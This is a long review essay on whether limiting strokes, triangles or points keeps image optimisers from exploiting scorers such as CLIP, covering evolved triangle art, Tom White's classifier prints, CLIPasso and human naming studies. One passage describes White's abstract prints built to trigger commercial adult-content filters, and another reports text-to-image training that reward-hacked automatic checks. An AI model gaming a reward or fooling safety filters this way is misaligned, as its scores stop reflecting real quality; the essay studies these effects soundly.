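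If that judgement is right, the search method, PGPE, accounts for some of the protection against exploits that one might credit to the triangles. A plausible reason is that PGPE compares many slightly altered arrangements and moves toward regions where they score well on average. An exploit that needs dozens of triangles in precise positions would lose most of its score under these random changes, so the search would be unlikely to move toward it. The changes would then act like augmentation, applied to the triangles instead of the finished image.

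Tian and Ha offer a different explanation, that evolution concentrates on placing the triangles while gradient search concentrates on blending their colours. Their experiments with copying pictures fit this. Gradient search also added textures absent from the original there, especially in the background, and evolution got a slightly better match. A score based on pixel differences doesn't reward invented textures, so these came from an imperfect search rather than exploitation. The muddier pictures that gradients produced with CLIP may have the same cause.

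The comparison also puts the gradient method at a slight disadvantage. Tian and Ha call their version "reasonably working" and say that making it work ideally would take a separate study. They show a few examples but no CLIP scores. Higher scores for worse-looking gradient pictures would suggest exploitation, while lower scores would suggest a poorly tuned search.

Freiberger and colleagues give scores for both gradient and evolutionary search on their ten painting titles. The gradient search that reached about 0.54 adjusted 338,688 pixel values directly. The evolution strategy CMA-ES, which reached between 0.32 and 0.38, adjusted 7,056 numbers that a decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into a picture. Freiberger and colleagues attribute the lower score to both the restricted space and the lack of gradients, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

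Even so, the evolved image scored higher on the paintings' titles than the real paintings did. The evolutionary search took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or more than half a million scored images, while the gradient search took 1,000 steps. An evolution strategy can evidently exploit CLIP if it has enough time and a rich enough encoding. A run of 2,000 steps with a few hundred triangle parameters gives it less time and a less rich encoding.

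### "Aligned with human interpretation"

Tian and Ha say that their pictures are "aligned with human interpretation of language", and they support this by printing the pictures next to the texts that produced them. They didn't ask anyone to name the pictures or match them to texts, and they didn't check the pictures with a held-out scorer.

Some of the texts, such as "Self", would also be hard to use in a naming test because they have no clear right answer. "Walt Disney World" would work better because a castle is a specific thing to recognize, and Tian and Ha point to castle shapes that emerge during the run. Someone who hadn't seen the title might also name the castles, but no one has measured how often.

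The paper argues for the alignment on the grounds that CLIP learned from real images paired with real text. That is little evidence about images that a search has tuned for the score. CLIP can also respond to things that people can't see. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that paintings by people and by AI fall into separate regions of CLIP's image space, and that changes almost invisible to a human viewer can move a painting far along the directions that separate them. These findings concern image vectors, not scores against a text, so they don't show that the triangle pictures are illegible, only that training on human captions doesn't guarantee human-like vision.

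Tian is more cautious in a post for Google's Magenta project, writing that the pictures "make sense when we consider how humans may interpret the language" and that the work "opens more questions than it answers". He also presents it as a tool that gives an artist several results to choose from. An artist who discards the meaningless ones is a very effective safeguard against exploitation, but the legibility of the chosen pictures is then little evidence of the triangles' effect.

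The sequel, *Evolving Three Dimension (3D) Abstract Art* (Tian, 2023), places the triangles in a transparent cube, views the cube through several virtual cameras and maximizes the average CLIP score of the views. Each triangle now has 13 parameters because its corners need a third coordinate. The search uses CMA-ES for 1,200 steps with 128 candidates per step. Tian tried "Walt Disney World" with 10, 25, 50 and 100 triangles and, again judging by eye, found that the program formed the general outline first and used additional triangles for detail.

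In one example, two of the cameras had the text "Walt Disney World" and the other two had "an annoyed cat". A single arrangement of triangles looked like one or the other depending on the side it was viewed from. A set of simple shapes can therefore depict two unrelated things at once, which weakens the case that simple shapes can only produce a faithful depiction.

Tian also tried giving every triangle the same fixed transparency. The search could no longer make a triangle invisible by fading it out, so N came closer to a true count of the visible triangles. He found that this made the scene look more consistent but limited what it could express, since small triangles had to be as opaque as large ones.

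### A program that lays down strokes

Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, combined evolution with an image-text scorer a few months before Tian and Ha did. They evolved a program that draws strokes rather than the strokes themselves. The program is a neural version of a Lindenmayer system, a set of rules that expands a short starting sequence into a long one. Small neural networks carry out the expansion and output the strokes. The evolutionary search compares two drawings and keeps the program that drew the higher-scoring one as the parent of new variants.

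In such a system, the number of strokes is a poor measure of complexity, because one change to the rules can alter many strokes at once and repeating a pattern adds almost nothing to the program. Tian and Ha note that the method is good at patterns with complex spatial relations, to which their own independent triangles are less suited.

The scorer was a pair of networks similar to CLIP, trained on a larger collection of web images and text called ALIGN. The encoding, the search and the scorer all differ from Tian and Ha's, so comparing the two systems' pictures can't show what the choice of strokes or triangles contributed.

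### Evolution with newer scorers

CLIP is still used to guide evolution. *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025) uses it with CMA-ES to steer simulated life forms toward a description. *Emergence of Painting Ability via Recognition-Driven Evolution* (Lin, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies photographs in a few strokes, but it uses gradients, despite the reference to evolution in the title. CLIP recognized the subject of 24.7 per cent of the system's black line drawings at 32 strokes, 9.5 per cent at 16 and 2.6 per cent at 4. Because CLIP had also guided the drawing, these figures probably overstate how recognizable the drawings are, yet they are still low at the tighter budgets.

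Other recent systems replace the CLIP score with a large model that takes images as input and generates explanations for its choices. In *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), Banarse, Todd and colleagues had Google's Gemini choose between two 3D forms at a time, each grown from simple shapes such as spheres and horns. A run evolved a population of 16 forms over 200 generations, with 1,600 choices in all. They gave Gemini a target, such as a chicken, and asked it to pick the form that looked most like the target or showed most promise.

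Gemini's choices often led the search to a recognizable image of the wrong thing. When the target was a centric diatom, a microscopic alga with a round glassy shell, runs often got stuck on forms like sea urchins. These were round and detailed, and Gemini kept choosing them because their spikes passed for the cellular detail it was selecting for. Other runs ended in tight spirals like ammonites because this set of shapes produces them easily.

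Banarse and colleagues also found that a complex starting form gave worse results than a plain stack of spheres, because good changes got lost in the clutter. This supports starting simple, which a program can do without a cap on the final number of shapes. The researchers didn't ask outside viewers to name the forms. The verdict that the last chickens were "unmistakably chicken-like" comes from Gemini's summary of its own run.

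*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human users of Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked, with AI models. A small neural network generates each image by computing a colour for every position. The AI models had no fixed target, and each run produced an archive of 2,000 images.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the choosing under its ordinary instructions, the archives contained many recognizable but repetitive forms. When Earle and colleagues gave it many different personalities, between 10 and 20 per cent of the images were uninterpretable fine patterns, which they compare to adversarial attacks. Those archives scored very high on an automatic measure of how varied a model's captions for the images were. With 1,000 personalities they scored 0.734, against 0.730 for the archive that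 people had made. Two smaller Qwen models, also choosing under ordinary instructions, filled their archives with fine-grained noise. All of these runs used the same image encoding, so the difference between pictures and noise came from the model doing the choosing and its instructions.

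## Tom White's ink drawings for image classifiers

About three years before OpenAI released CLIP, the artist Tom White began making prints for computer vision systems to recognize. His program arranges strokes of ink until image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, label the result as a tick, a cello or a starfish. White used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories. His prints were an early test of the stroke-budget idea, since the program had only simple marks to work with. White also scored each drawing with several different networks, a safeguard that CLIPDraw and the triangle program lacked.

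### Random search with several classifiers

*Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes a program that varies only the placement, thickness and ink colour of the strokes. The program scores each drawing for the chosen label with an ensemble of classifiers, then changes the strokes at random and uses the new scores to choose the next changes. Like an evolution strategy, this random search needs no gradients from the classifiers. Vincent (2018) reports in *What algorithmic art can teach us about artificial intelligence* that a single image can take days.

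A classifier computes a number z for each of its 1,000 labels and converts these into probabilities. For the label "tick", the probability is

p(tick) = exp(z_tick) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. The probability is high when the evidence for a tick far exceeds the evidence for everything else on the list. But the list has no entry for "scribble" or "not a photograph". Hertzmann (2019), in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, points out that these classifiers learn only to tell photographs from one another. A drawing therefore needs the cues that separate ticks from the other categories, and the program loses nothing by leaving out the rest of the animal. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, notes that a network could in principle tell zebras from horses just by looking for stripes. A program drawing for such a network could get away with a patch of stripes.

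*From Language Games to Drawing Games* (Fernando, Zenkova and colleagues, 2020) reports that, besides restricting strokes, White's program varied the lighting, viewpoint and hue of the drawing, a form of augmentation. The paper describes the ensemble as White's way around a known weakness of single ImageNet networks, which can confidently label a meaningless image. White then printed the drawings and tested the classifiers on photographs of the prints, so patterns that depend on exact pixel values were unlikely to survive. Vincent reports that White also chose starting colours and line thicknesses and threw out prints he didn't like.

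If the prints are legible, any of these could be the reason. White doesn't compare different numbers of strokes, or an ensemble with a single classifier.

### The tick print

White's most thoroughly tested print is the tick. The program used six classifiers to make it, and White then tested a photograph of the print on those six and seven others. All thirteen gave "tick" a very high score, generally far above the other labels in their top five.

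He also tested the print on InceptionResNetV2, a network which had not been used to make it. The network responded more strongly to the print than to any of the 50 tick photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which holds images kept aside for testing.

White's drawings transfer much better than Nara and Matsui's adversarial doodles, few of which fool a second classifier. This rules out the simplest kind of exploitation, in which an image relies on the peculiarities of the network that scored it. White proposes the name "whiteboard attack" for an image that someone makes using only training data, without access to the target network, and that may work even on network designs nobody has invented yet.

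White interprets the result as abstraction, using the comics theorist Scott McCloud's phrase "amplification through simplification". A cartoonist strengthens the meaning of an image by removing the details particular to one individual and keeping those the whole category shares. On this reading, the print gets a stronger response than the photographs because it contains only what makes a tick a tick, while each photograph shows a particular tick in a particular place. A stroke budget should encourage this kind of abstraction because it leaves no room for incidental detail.

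The print could also be a superstimulus, a term from animal behaviour research for a simplified and exaggerated object that provokes a stronger response than the real thing. In that case, the program would have found the marks that increase z_tick and used many of them. The print would work on other classifiers because they learned to respond to the same marks, but a person might not recognize anything in them.

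Both readings predict all of White's scores, so the scores are not evidence for one over the other. His drawings outscored real photographs, but that doesn't show they are good likenesses, because Freiberger and colleagues' unrecognizable image outscored real paintings.

Evans treats the two as compatible. He argues that artists make superstimuli for human vision, and that a good caricature exaggerates and depicts at the same time. He adds that White's images often look like their subjects to people. For at least some subjects, then, I(k), the best score of an illegible drawing, might be no higher than L(k), the best score of a legible one. To find out whether the tick is such a case, someone would have to show the drawing to people who don't know what it depicts.

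### Twelve students and four labels

White tested some of his drawings on people, though not the tick. He gave a four-question survey to twelve students who didn't know the research. Each question showed two drawings of the same category and explained that both were meant to represent a type of real-world object. The students chose from the same four labels each time: chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish. All twelve answered every question correctly.

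The twelve students who matched all four labels correctly weren't just guessing. A student who assigned the labels at random, using each once, would get them all right one time in 24, and twelve students would almost never all do so. If each student recognized two of the pairs and guessed the other two, each would have an even chance of a perfect score, and all twelve would get one about once in 4,000 surveys. So most of the students could probably place at least three of the pairs. They didn't need to recognize the fourth, because only one label was left.

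However, matching a pair of drawings to one of these four labels is easy. A student could pick "starfish" after noticing arms radiating from a centre, or "tripod" after noticing long straight legs. Dujmović and colleagues removed this kind of help by using look-alike labels, but White's four categories have very little in common. Showing two drawings at a time made the task even easier, because any feature they shared was a clue.

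If the same survey used the tick print, with "tick" in place of "chicken", a roundish shape with several short legs would be enough for a viewer to choose "tick" over a tripod, a cabbage or a starfish. Without a list, the viewer would have to think of a tick before a spider, a beetle or a crab, or before deciding that the print showed no animal. The classifiers picked "tick" out of 1,000 labels, and a four-way choice can't show whether people come anywhere near that. A survey that offered "spider" and "beetle" as alternatives would be harder, and free naming, which other researchers have since used for CLIPasso's sketches, would be harder still.

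The choice of drawings matters too. White doesn't explain how he picked the eight in the survey, and he was already discarding prints he found unattractive. Dujmović and colleagues measured how much such choices can affect a result. They had one group of people pick the best and worst likeness from five fooling images in each of ten categories. Other participants then chose between four labels for each image. They agreed with the network well above chance on the best likenesses and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both sets. Eight drawings from four categories are therefore weak evidence for a claim about the whole method, and surveying more students wouldn't change that.

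Critics' descriptions of the prints are less encouraging than the survey. Hertzmann calls them "barely-recognizable abstractions of real-world objects". Vincent writes that people see "haphazard arrangements of lines and blobs", and that the cello becomes visible if you know what to look for. White says that visitors to his exhibitions found the drawings evocative of familiar objects. None of these accounts is a measurement, but they are compatible, since a drawing can be hard to name and still be easy to match to its label.

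### "Pitch Dream" and the adult-content filters

In 2018 White used the same method with pornographic images as the training material, producing abstract prints that online filters classify as adult content. *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship* (Bailey, 2018) reports White's results for one of them, "Pitch Dream". Google's SafeSearch rated it "adult" and "racy" with high confidence, and filters from Amazon and Yahoo classified it as explicit nudity. The gallery page *Pitch Dream* describes the work as a screen print in just four layers of ink.

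A companion print, "Mustard Dream", scored 92.4 per cent for explicit nudity on Amazon's filter, and Tumblr also flagged it. White compared it with the 20,000 or so prints in the Museum of Modern Art's collection in New York. According to Bailey, Google's and Amazon's filters would have blocked it before any of them.

Le Random, a digital art collection, owns a third print from that year, "Crimson Dream", and reports that SafeSearch still rated it likely "adult" and very likely "racy" five years later. White's idea of an attack that works on future systems held up in this case.

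Bailey finds the images innocuous. Hertzmann calls them "pure abstraction" but adds that they feel "oddly pornographic". Hertzmann knew what the images were for, and nobody seems to have asked viewers who didn't know. Even if the images do feel that way, an image can be suggestive without showing a body.

These prints are the clearest evidence from White's work against the strong claim that limiting strokes prevents exploitation of scores. They consist of broad, visible marks in a few colours, with no fine noise for a filter to detect. They depict nothing in particular, yet they outscored a museum-sized collection of prints. A restricted drawing system can therefore produce high-scoring images that don't depict the subject.

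It is less clear how far this carries over to other subjects. "Adult content" covers many kinds of image that have no outline in common, so colours and soft curves may be the best cues a filter can learn. A starfish has a distinctive shape, and drawing that shape may be the easiest way for a program with few strokes to score well. Bailey also describes Tumblr's filter as flagging many harmless things, so its result for "Mustard Dream" is weak evidence.

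### What agreement between scorers can remove

White's ensemble probably did keep out many meaningless drawings. A simplified model shows both why it would and where its protection stops. Suppose that classifier m gives image x a score made up of three parts:

score_m(x) = d(x) + e(x) + u_m(x)

Here d is how well the image depicts the subject, e is an error that all the classifiers share, and u_m is a quirk of classifier m alone. The average over M classifiers is

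d(x) + e(x) + [ u_1(x) + … + u_M(x) ] / M

If the quirks are independent and similar in size, averaging M classifiers shrinks them by a factor of √M. With six classifiers, the typical combined quirk is about 41 per cent as large as a single one. Averaging does not reduce the shared error e, however many classifiers are used, so a search can still gain from e when it can no longer gain much from quirks.

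White's cello print seems to reflect an error that the networks share. Behind the strings and curves of the instrument is a second shape, which White told Vincent was the cellist. Many of the training photographs show someone playing the cello, so the networks learned to count the player as evidence for the instrument. Any network trained on the same photographs would probably do the same, so adding more of them to the ensemble would make drawing the cellist a more reliable way to score well.

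The seven extra classifiers that tested the tick were also trained on ImageNet, so they are a good check for quirks of the first six but not for anything that every network learns from ImageNet. For a drawing of an eye, White trained several networks on his own collection of more than a thousand photographs of eyes and used them to guide the drawing. He then submitted the result to Google's commercial image service, whose training data he didn't know, and its labels included "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This is better evidence than another ImageNet score, although the adult-content prints also succeeded with filters from several companies.

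Researchers have measured how well agreement between networks predicts what people see, and their results seem to conflict. The discouraging evidence comes from 20 images that Dujmović and colleagues selected because ten classifiers largely agreed on them. Two randomly chosen networks gave an image the same label more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time. Selecting for agreement between networks had done almost nothing to increase their agreement with people. But the researchers had first removed any image that looked like its category, so their experiment proves that shared errors exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

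Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal response matched its response to a real photograph. When they matched the late stages of the network, people sorting the images into 16 categories did little better than chance. However, the images that other networks could recognize tended to be the ones that people could recognize. Much of the gap between the network and people therefore came from quirks of that one network, which checking images with a second network can detect.

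The other networks in that experiment were not used to make the images, so it supports using a held-out scorer more than it supports using an ensemble. A researcher with seven good scorers has to decide how many to use to guide the search and how many to hold out to check the results.

The same limit has appeared in training image generators. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training only on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains what the prompt asks for, often led to simplified compositions with no background. A penalty for straying from the original model mostly slowed this down, and runs with and without the penalty looked similar once they reached the same score. The paper proposes optimizing several different rewards at once. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that combining rewards only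 partly solves the problem, because quite different reward models all gave high scores to images with visible defects. Adding a small model, trained on a curated set of images, to penalize those defects helped more.

CLIP models are known to share the error of responding to written words when they score drawings, so an ensemble of OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP would still give a high score to the letters C-A-T. Adding a scorer trained on images without text would help more than adding a third ordinary CLIP model.

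## CLIPasso sketches at 4 to 32 strokes, judged by people

CLIPasso turns a photograph of an object into a line drawing with a fixed number of black strokes. Vinker, Pajouheshgar and colleagues (2022) vary that number in *CLIPasso* to make the drawing more or less abstract. Two of them later joined a larger group that asked people to name 8,192 CLIPasso sketches made at four stroke budgets. Since the rest of the program stayed the same, this comes close to a direct test of whether a stroke budget limits exploitation of CLIP scores. But CLIPasso, unlike CLIPDraw, works from a photograph, which may prevent most exploitation before the budget has any effect.

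### A photograph instead of a phrase

CLIPasso first finds the parts of the photograph that stand out and places its starting curves there. A differentiable renderer then turns the curves into pixels, CLIP's image network processes both the sketch and the photograph, and the program moves the control points to make the two responses more alike. In outline, it lowers

loss = w · D_final(sketch, photo) + Σ D_l(sketch, photo)

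where D_final is the distance between the two vectors that CLIP puts out at the end, D_l is the distance between the network's activations at an intermediate layer l, and w sets the balance.

Matching only the final vectors would be a weak constraint. When Feather and colleagues matched images to photographs only at a network's late stages, people could hardly recognize the images.

The intermediate layers also constrain layout, because their activations depend much more on where things are in the image. A sketch matches the photograph at these layers only if it has similar lines in similar places. On the *CLIPasso* (2022) project page, Vinker and colleagues call these layers the key to the method's success and say that without them the sketch would not resemble the photograph.

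This should block the shortcuts that CLIPDraw takes. Adding the written word "horse" might bring the sketch's final vector closer to a horse photograph's, but it would put letters where the photograph has legs. A second horse would add edges where the photograph has none. CLIPDraw doesn't penalize these additions for being in the wrong place, because its text prompt doesn't specify where anything should go.

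As further safeguards, CLIPasso starts its curves on the subject and uses augmentation. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) kept the augmentation when they extended CLIPasso to build *SketchXplain*.

If a 16-stroke CLIPasso horse looks like a horse, the photograph it was drawn from is a more likely reason than the stroke limit. CLIPasso is more useful for finding out how much harder a tight stroke budget makes a sketch to recognize. Vinker and colleagues suggest that the effect is small, and say that viewers can recognize a flamingo and a horse drawn with only a few strokes. But the caption names both animals, which makes them much easier to recognize.

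### Naming sketches from a list of 1,854 labels

*SEVA* (Sketch-based Evaluations of Visual Abstraction) tested this with 128 everyday concepts, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car", and 16 photographs of each. The 5,563 participants, recruited online, had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing. They saw a photograph with its label and tried to make the concept recognizable, using the photograph only as a reminder. The instructions ruled out background scenery, arrows and text, so participants couldn't take the shortcut of writing the word. They produced 89,797 usable sketches and drew more strokes when they had more time.

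Another study asked 1,709 people to name a sample of 8,192 of these sketches, one for each photograph at each time limit. They typed a guess and picked from a menu of 1,854 labels, with up to five guesses per sketch. A random guess would be right about 0.05 per cent of the time.

| Time to draw | Correct labels | Spread of labels (entropy) | Relatedness of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
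| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

The entropy is higher when people give many different labels and lower when they agree, even on a wrong label. The last column would be about 0.5 if people used all the wrong labels equally often, and it approaches 1 when they favour those close in meaning to the right one. So even for the 4-second sketches, people's wrong labels tended to be related to the right one.

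Four out of five labels were wrong even at 32 seconds, but this doesn't mean that four out of five sketches were unreadable. The researchers pooled the labels for all 16 sketches of a concept and calculated the share that were correct. If the pool includes extra guesses, as their description suggests, someone who typed "wolf" and then "dog" for a sketch of a dog would count as half right. About 90 per cent of the people drawing used a mouse or trackpad, and the study didn't select them for artistic training. The rise from 3.1 to 19.9 per cent is more informative than either figure alone.

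The researchers then ran CLIPasso on the same 2,048 photographs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, and 1,481 people named the sketches in the same way.

### Equally recognizable but mistaken for different things

*SEVA* reports that CLIPasso's sketches were about as recognizable as human sketches at each level. If so, people correctly labelled only a few per cent of the 4-stroke sketches and about a fifth of the 32-stroke ones.

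The supporting statistic is an adjusted R² of 0.64, so the recognizability of the human sketches accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in CLIPasso's. Concepts that were easy to recognize in one set tended to be easy in the other, and sparse sketches did badly in both. But R² doesn't show whether the two sets were equally recognizable. It would be 1 even if CLIPasso's accuracy were exactly half the human figure for every concept.

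Matching seconds to strokes by number is also arbitrary, although an earlier paper on the project describes the two collections as parallel (Mukherjee, 2023). A person may draw more or fewer than four strokes in four seconds, and one long curve may replace several short ones. With a different pairing, CLIPasso might have come out ahead of the human sketches or behind them.

The second finding concerns all the labels that people gave, right and wrong. For each concept and level, the researchers compared the labels for human sketches with those for CLIPasso's using the Jensen-Shannon distance. Write p for the share of people's answers that a label received for the human sketches, q for its share for CLIPasso's, and m for the average of the two. The distance is

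√( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

where each sum runs over all the labels. It is 0 when both sets of sketches get the same labels equally often, and 1 when they have no label in common.

Here is an invented example for sparse sketches of a lion:

| Label | Human sketches | CLIPasso sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20% | 20% |
| Dog | 40% | 0% |
| Cat | 40% | 0% |
| Broom | 0% | 40% |
| Tree | 0% | 40% |

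Both sets are correct 20 per cent of the time. "Lion" adds nothing to the distance because its share is the same in both. Each of the other labels received 40 per cent of the answers in one set and none in the other, so its average share is 20 per cent and it contributes 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.4 to the sum for the set where it appears. The two sums are 0.8 each, and the distance is √0.8, or about 0.89. If people had also mistaken CLIPasso's lions for dogs and cats, in the same proportions, the distance would have been 0, so two sets with equal accuracy can be almost any distance apart.

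In *SEVA*, the distance was smallest for the most detailed sketches and largest for the sparsest. The researchers conclude that people and CLIPasso take different approaches to preserving an object's meaning when a sketch must be very sparse.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the mistakes were equally different at every level. If people name both sets correctly with the same frequency a, and their wrong answers never overlap, the distance is √(1 − a), which falls from 0.98 to 0.89 as accuracy rises from 3.1 to 19.9 per cent. Chance adds to the effect, because each comparison rests on roughly 200 responses per set, and when those are scattered over many labels, even two samples of answers to the same sketches will differ. To correct for both effects, one could split the human sketches into two halves at each level and use the distance between the halves as a baseline. The pattern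 would remain only if CLIPasso's distance from the human sketches exceeded that baseline by more at 4 strokes than at 32.

### Saying too little or exploiting the score

The low accuracy of CLIPasso's 4-stroke sketches is not evidence that they exploit CLIP, because a sparse sketch can be hard to recognize without any exploitation. The people who drew for four seconds were not trying to raise a score, and viewers still gave the wrong label about 97 per cent of the time. An oval with four lines under it, for example, has too little detail to distinguish a horse from a dog or a table.

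The differences in labels are more suggestive of exploitation, but they also have other possible explanations. Someone with four seconds to draw a rabbit will probably draw the ears. CLIPasso may use one of its four strokes for the curve of the back because the photograph has a long edge there. Viewers would then mislabel the two rabbits in different ways, even without any exploitation of CLIP. People may also share drawing conventions that CLIPasso doesn't follow.

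CLIP's scores would help to separate the two explanations. When people's accuracy falls, a sketch's CLIP similarity to the photograph should also fall if the sketch contains too little detail, but stay high if the program is exploiting CLIP.

In *Conditional Human Sketch Synthesis with Explicit Abstraction Control* (2023), Chen and Song ran CLIPasso on photographs of 100 shoes. They used CLIP L/14, a version of CLIP that had not guided the drawing, to measure how similar each sketch was to its photograph. They also checked how often the right photograph was among the ten most similar to the sketch.

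| Sketches | Similarity to the photograph | Right photograph in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPasso, 1 stroke | 45.8 | 14% |
| CLIPasso, 4 strokes | 55.7 | 21% |
| CLIPasso, 16 strokes | 67.9 | 61% |
| Human | 53.3 | 20% |

The similarities appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. These cosines are higher than the usual 0.3 or so for a picture and its caption because they compare two images, so the gap between image and text vectors doesn't lower them.

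CLIPasso's similarity score drops steeply as the number of strokes decreases. *SEVA* found that people's accuracy drops too, so most of the loss seems to come from the sketches becoming ambiguous. If CLIPasso could easily exploit CLIP with four strokes, its score should have dropped less.

However, the 4-stroke sketches still scored slightly higher than the human ones, which have up to 15 strokes. This may be because CLIPasso follows the outline of the particular shoe in the photograph while people draw a looser version, or because CLIP L/14 is closely related to the model that guided the drawing and shares some of its errors. Chen and Song didn't ask anyone to look at the sketches, and shoes may be unusual. The sketches and labels from *SEVA* are public, so someone could compute CLIP similarity for each of the 8,192 CLIPasso sketches and look for high-scoring ones that nobody can name.

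A held-out scorer can't fully replace people. *SEVA* also tested 17 vision models on the human sketches, training a simple classifier on each model's output to name what each sketch showed. CLIP was among the most accurate models and among the closest to people in which sketches it got right. But at every level of detail, no model agreed with people nearly as well as one group of people agreed with another.

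### Deleting parts of finished drawings

Another way to make a sparse sketch is to remove parts of a full one. The program can't invent new marks, which leaves very little room for exploitation, so this method gives a rough idea of how much legibility a sketch loses as marks are removed.

*Learning Deep Sketch Abstraction* (Muhammad, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained to shorten drawings of nine subjects, including cats, chairs and owls. The program goes through a drawing in pieces of five consecutive points and keeps or deletes each piece. In the basic version, it receives a reward of 1 for each piece it deletes and a penalty of 5 for each piece it keeps. At the end, it receives a reward of 100 if a classifier still labels the drawing correctly and a penalty of 100 if not. In a refined version, the reward also depends on how highly the classifier ranks the correct label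 along the way.

They tested the refined version on drawings by people and by a network that had learned from people, and compared it with deleting pieces at random.

| Drawings | Average points left | Accuracy after learned deletion | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, complete | 64.8 | 97.0% | – |
| Human, light deletion | 51.3 | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| Human, medium deletion | 43.3 | 80.8% | 74.6% |
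| Human, heavy deletion | 39.5 | 70.4% | 64.2% |
| Machine-made, complete | 69.6 | 99.6% | – |
| Machine-made, light deletion | 50.1 | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| Machine-made, medium deletion | 44.3 | 90.8% | 80.2% |
| Machine-made, heavy deletion | 37.6 | 79.4% | 69.2% |

Removing slightly under half the points from the machine-made drawings cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.6 to 79.4 per cent, even though the program used the same classifier's output to choose which points to delete. Accuracy was still about 10 percentage points higher than with random deletion, and about 6 higher for the human drawings.

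These percentages can't be compared directly with those from *SEVA*, because the classifier had nine options and would be right 11 per cent of the time by guessing. It was also trained only on complete drawings, so it may do worse with gaps that a person would fill in. Muhammad and colleagues showed 10 people 100 pairs of shortened drawings, but asked which one in each pair looked more appealing, not what it depicted. People chose the learned version 64.3 per cent of the time.

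Redrawing works much better than deleting. In *Abstracting Sketches through Simple Primitives*, Alaniz, Mancini and colleagues (2022) replaced each stroke of a human drawing with one of seven shapes, such as an arc, circle or triangle, stretched and rotated to fit. They measured the budget in information instead of strokes. One shape takes six numbers and a label, the same as three points of a hand-drawn stroke. They used the same nine subjects and a classifier trained on the original drawings.

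| Method | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, method of Muhammad and colleagues | 20.1% | 43.9% | 64.0% | 97.2% |
| Deletion, a later method | 26.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% | 97.2% |
| Replacement with seven shapes | 67.1% | 83.7% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Replacement, then selection of the best shapes | 77.2% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

If a typical drawing has about 65 points, as in the earlier study, 10 per cent of its information equals roughly two shapes, or six points of the original lines. Two shapes can show a head and an ear, but six points make only a couple of short dashes.

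The shape-fitting program was trained only to place each shape close to the original stroke, without using the classifier, so exploitation can't explain its high accuracy. The two deletion methods were trained on the classification task and still did far worse at the tightest budget. Accuracy also depends on the kind of primitive. At the 10 per cent budget, it was 46.0 per cent with only arcs and rose to 62.5 per cent when circles were added. A budget of two primitives is therefore a poor guide to legibility unless one also knows which primitives the program may use.

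The shapes lose their advantage when there is no limit, reaching 91.8 per cent against 97.2 for the original lines. For example, many people draw the outline of a shoe in a single stroke shaped like a closed L, and the program can only approximate it with a triangle.

### Strokes are a poor unit

CLIPasso's stroke count measures detail reasonably well because every stroke is a curve with the same small number of control points. Adding strokes therefore always adds adjustable parameters and puts more line on the page. Hand-drawn strokes have no such limit, and a single one can trace an entire shoe if the pen stays on the paper.

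Chen and Song tested strokes and points separately, using a network that was trained on human sketches and can draw with a specified number of either. They again used the 100 shoes and CLIP L/14.

| What they set | Similarity to the photograph | Right photograph in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 43.4 | 13% |
| 32 points | 47.3 | 17% |
| 64 points | 50.1 | 25% |
| 1 stroke | 46.4 | 18% |
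| 4 strokes | 47.8 | 21% |
| 16 strokes | 46.6 | 15% |

More points gave better matches, while more strokes made little difference. They conclude that the number of points influences abstraction more directly. The evidence is modest, since similarity scores differed by only a few points and no people judged the sketches. The 16-stroke result may also be too low, because no shoe in the training data had more than 15 strokes and the network tends to add stray marks when the stroke count exceeds those in its training data. The reasoning is still sound, because a flexible stroke can be arbitrarily complicated.

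A limit on strokes would barely constrain a program that might exploit CLIP if each stroke could have any number of control points. The word "cat" takes six strokes in capitals but only about one in joined-up handwriting, and a single long scribble could fill the canvas with texture. Limiting the total number of points would close this loophole, and CLIPasso does this automatically because each of its curves has a fixed number of control points.

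Even a good stroke count measures only one side of abstraction. Vinker (2023) notes in *CLIPascene* that earlier work often defined the level of abstraction by the number of strokes. *CLIPascene*, a later program that sketches whole scenes, treats simplicity separately from fidelity, which is how closely the lines follow the original. A 16-stroke tracing and a 16-stroke cartoon of the same cat are equally simple but differ in fidelity, and the cartoon may well be easier to name.

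### The same 24 strokes, placed differently

*SketchXplain* uses sketches to explain an image classifier's decisions, such as why it labelled a face "angry". Zhang and colleagues adapted CLIPasso to start strokes on fine lines in the photograph, such as wrinkles, and to favour areas that influenced the classifier's decision. Their program also rewards similarity to the classifier's label, with a tenth of the weight it gives to similarity to the photograph, and penalises sharply curved strokes.

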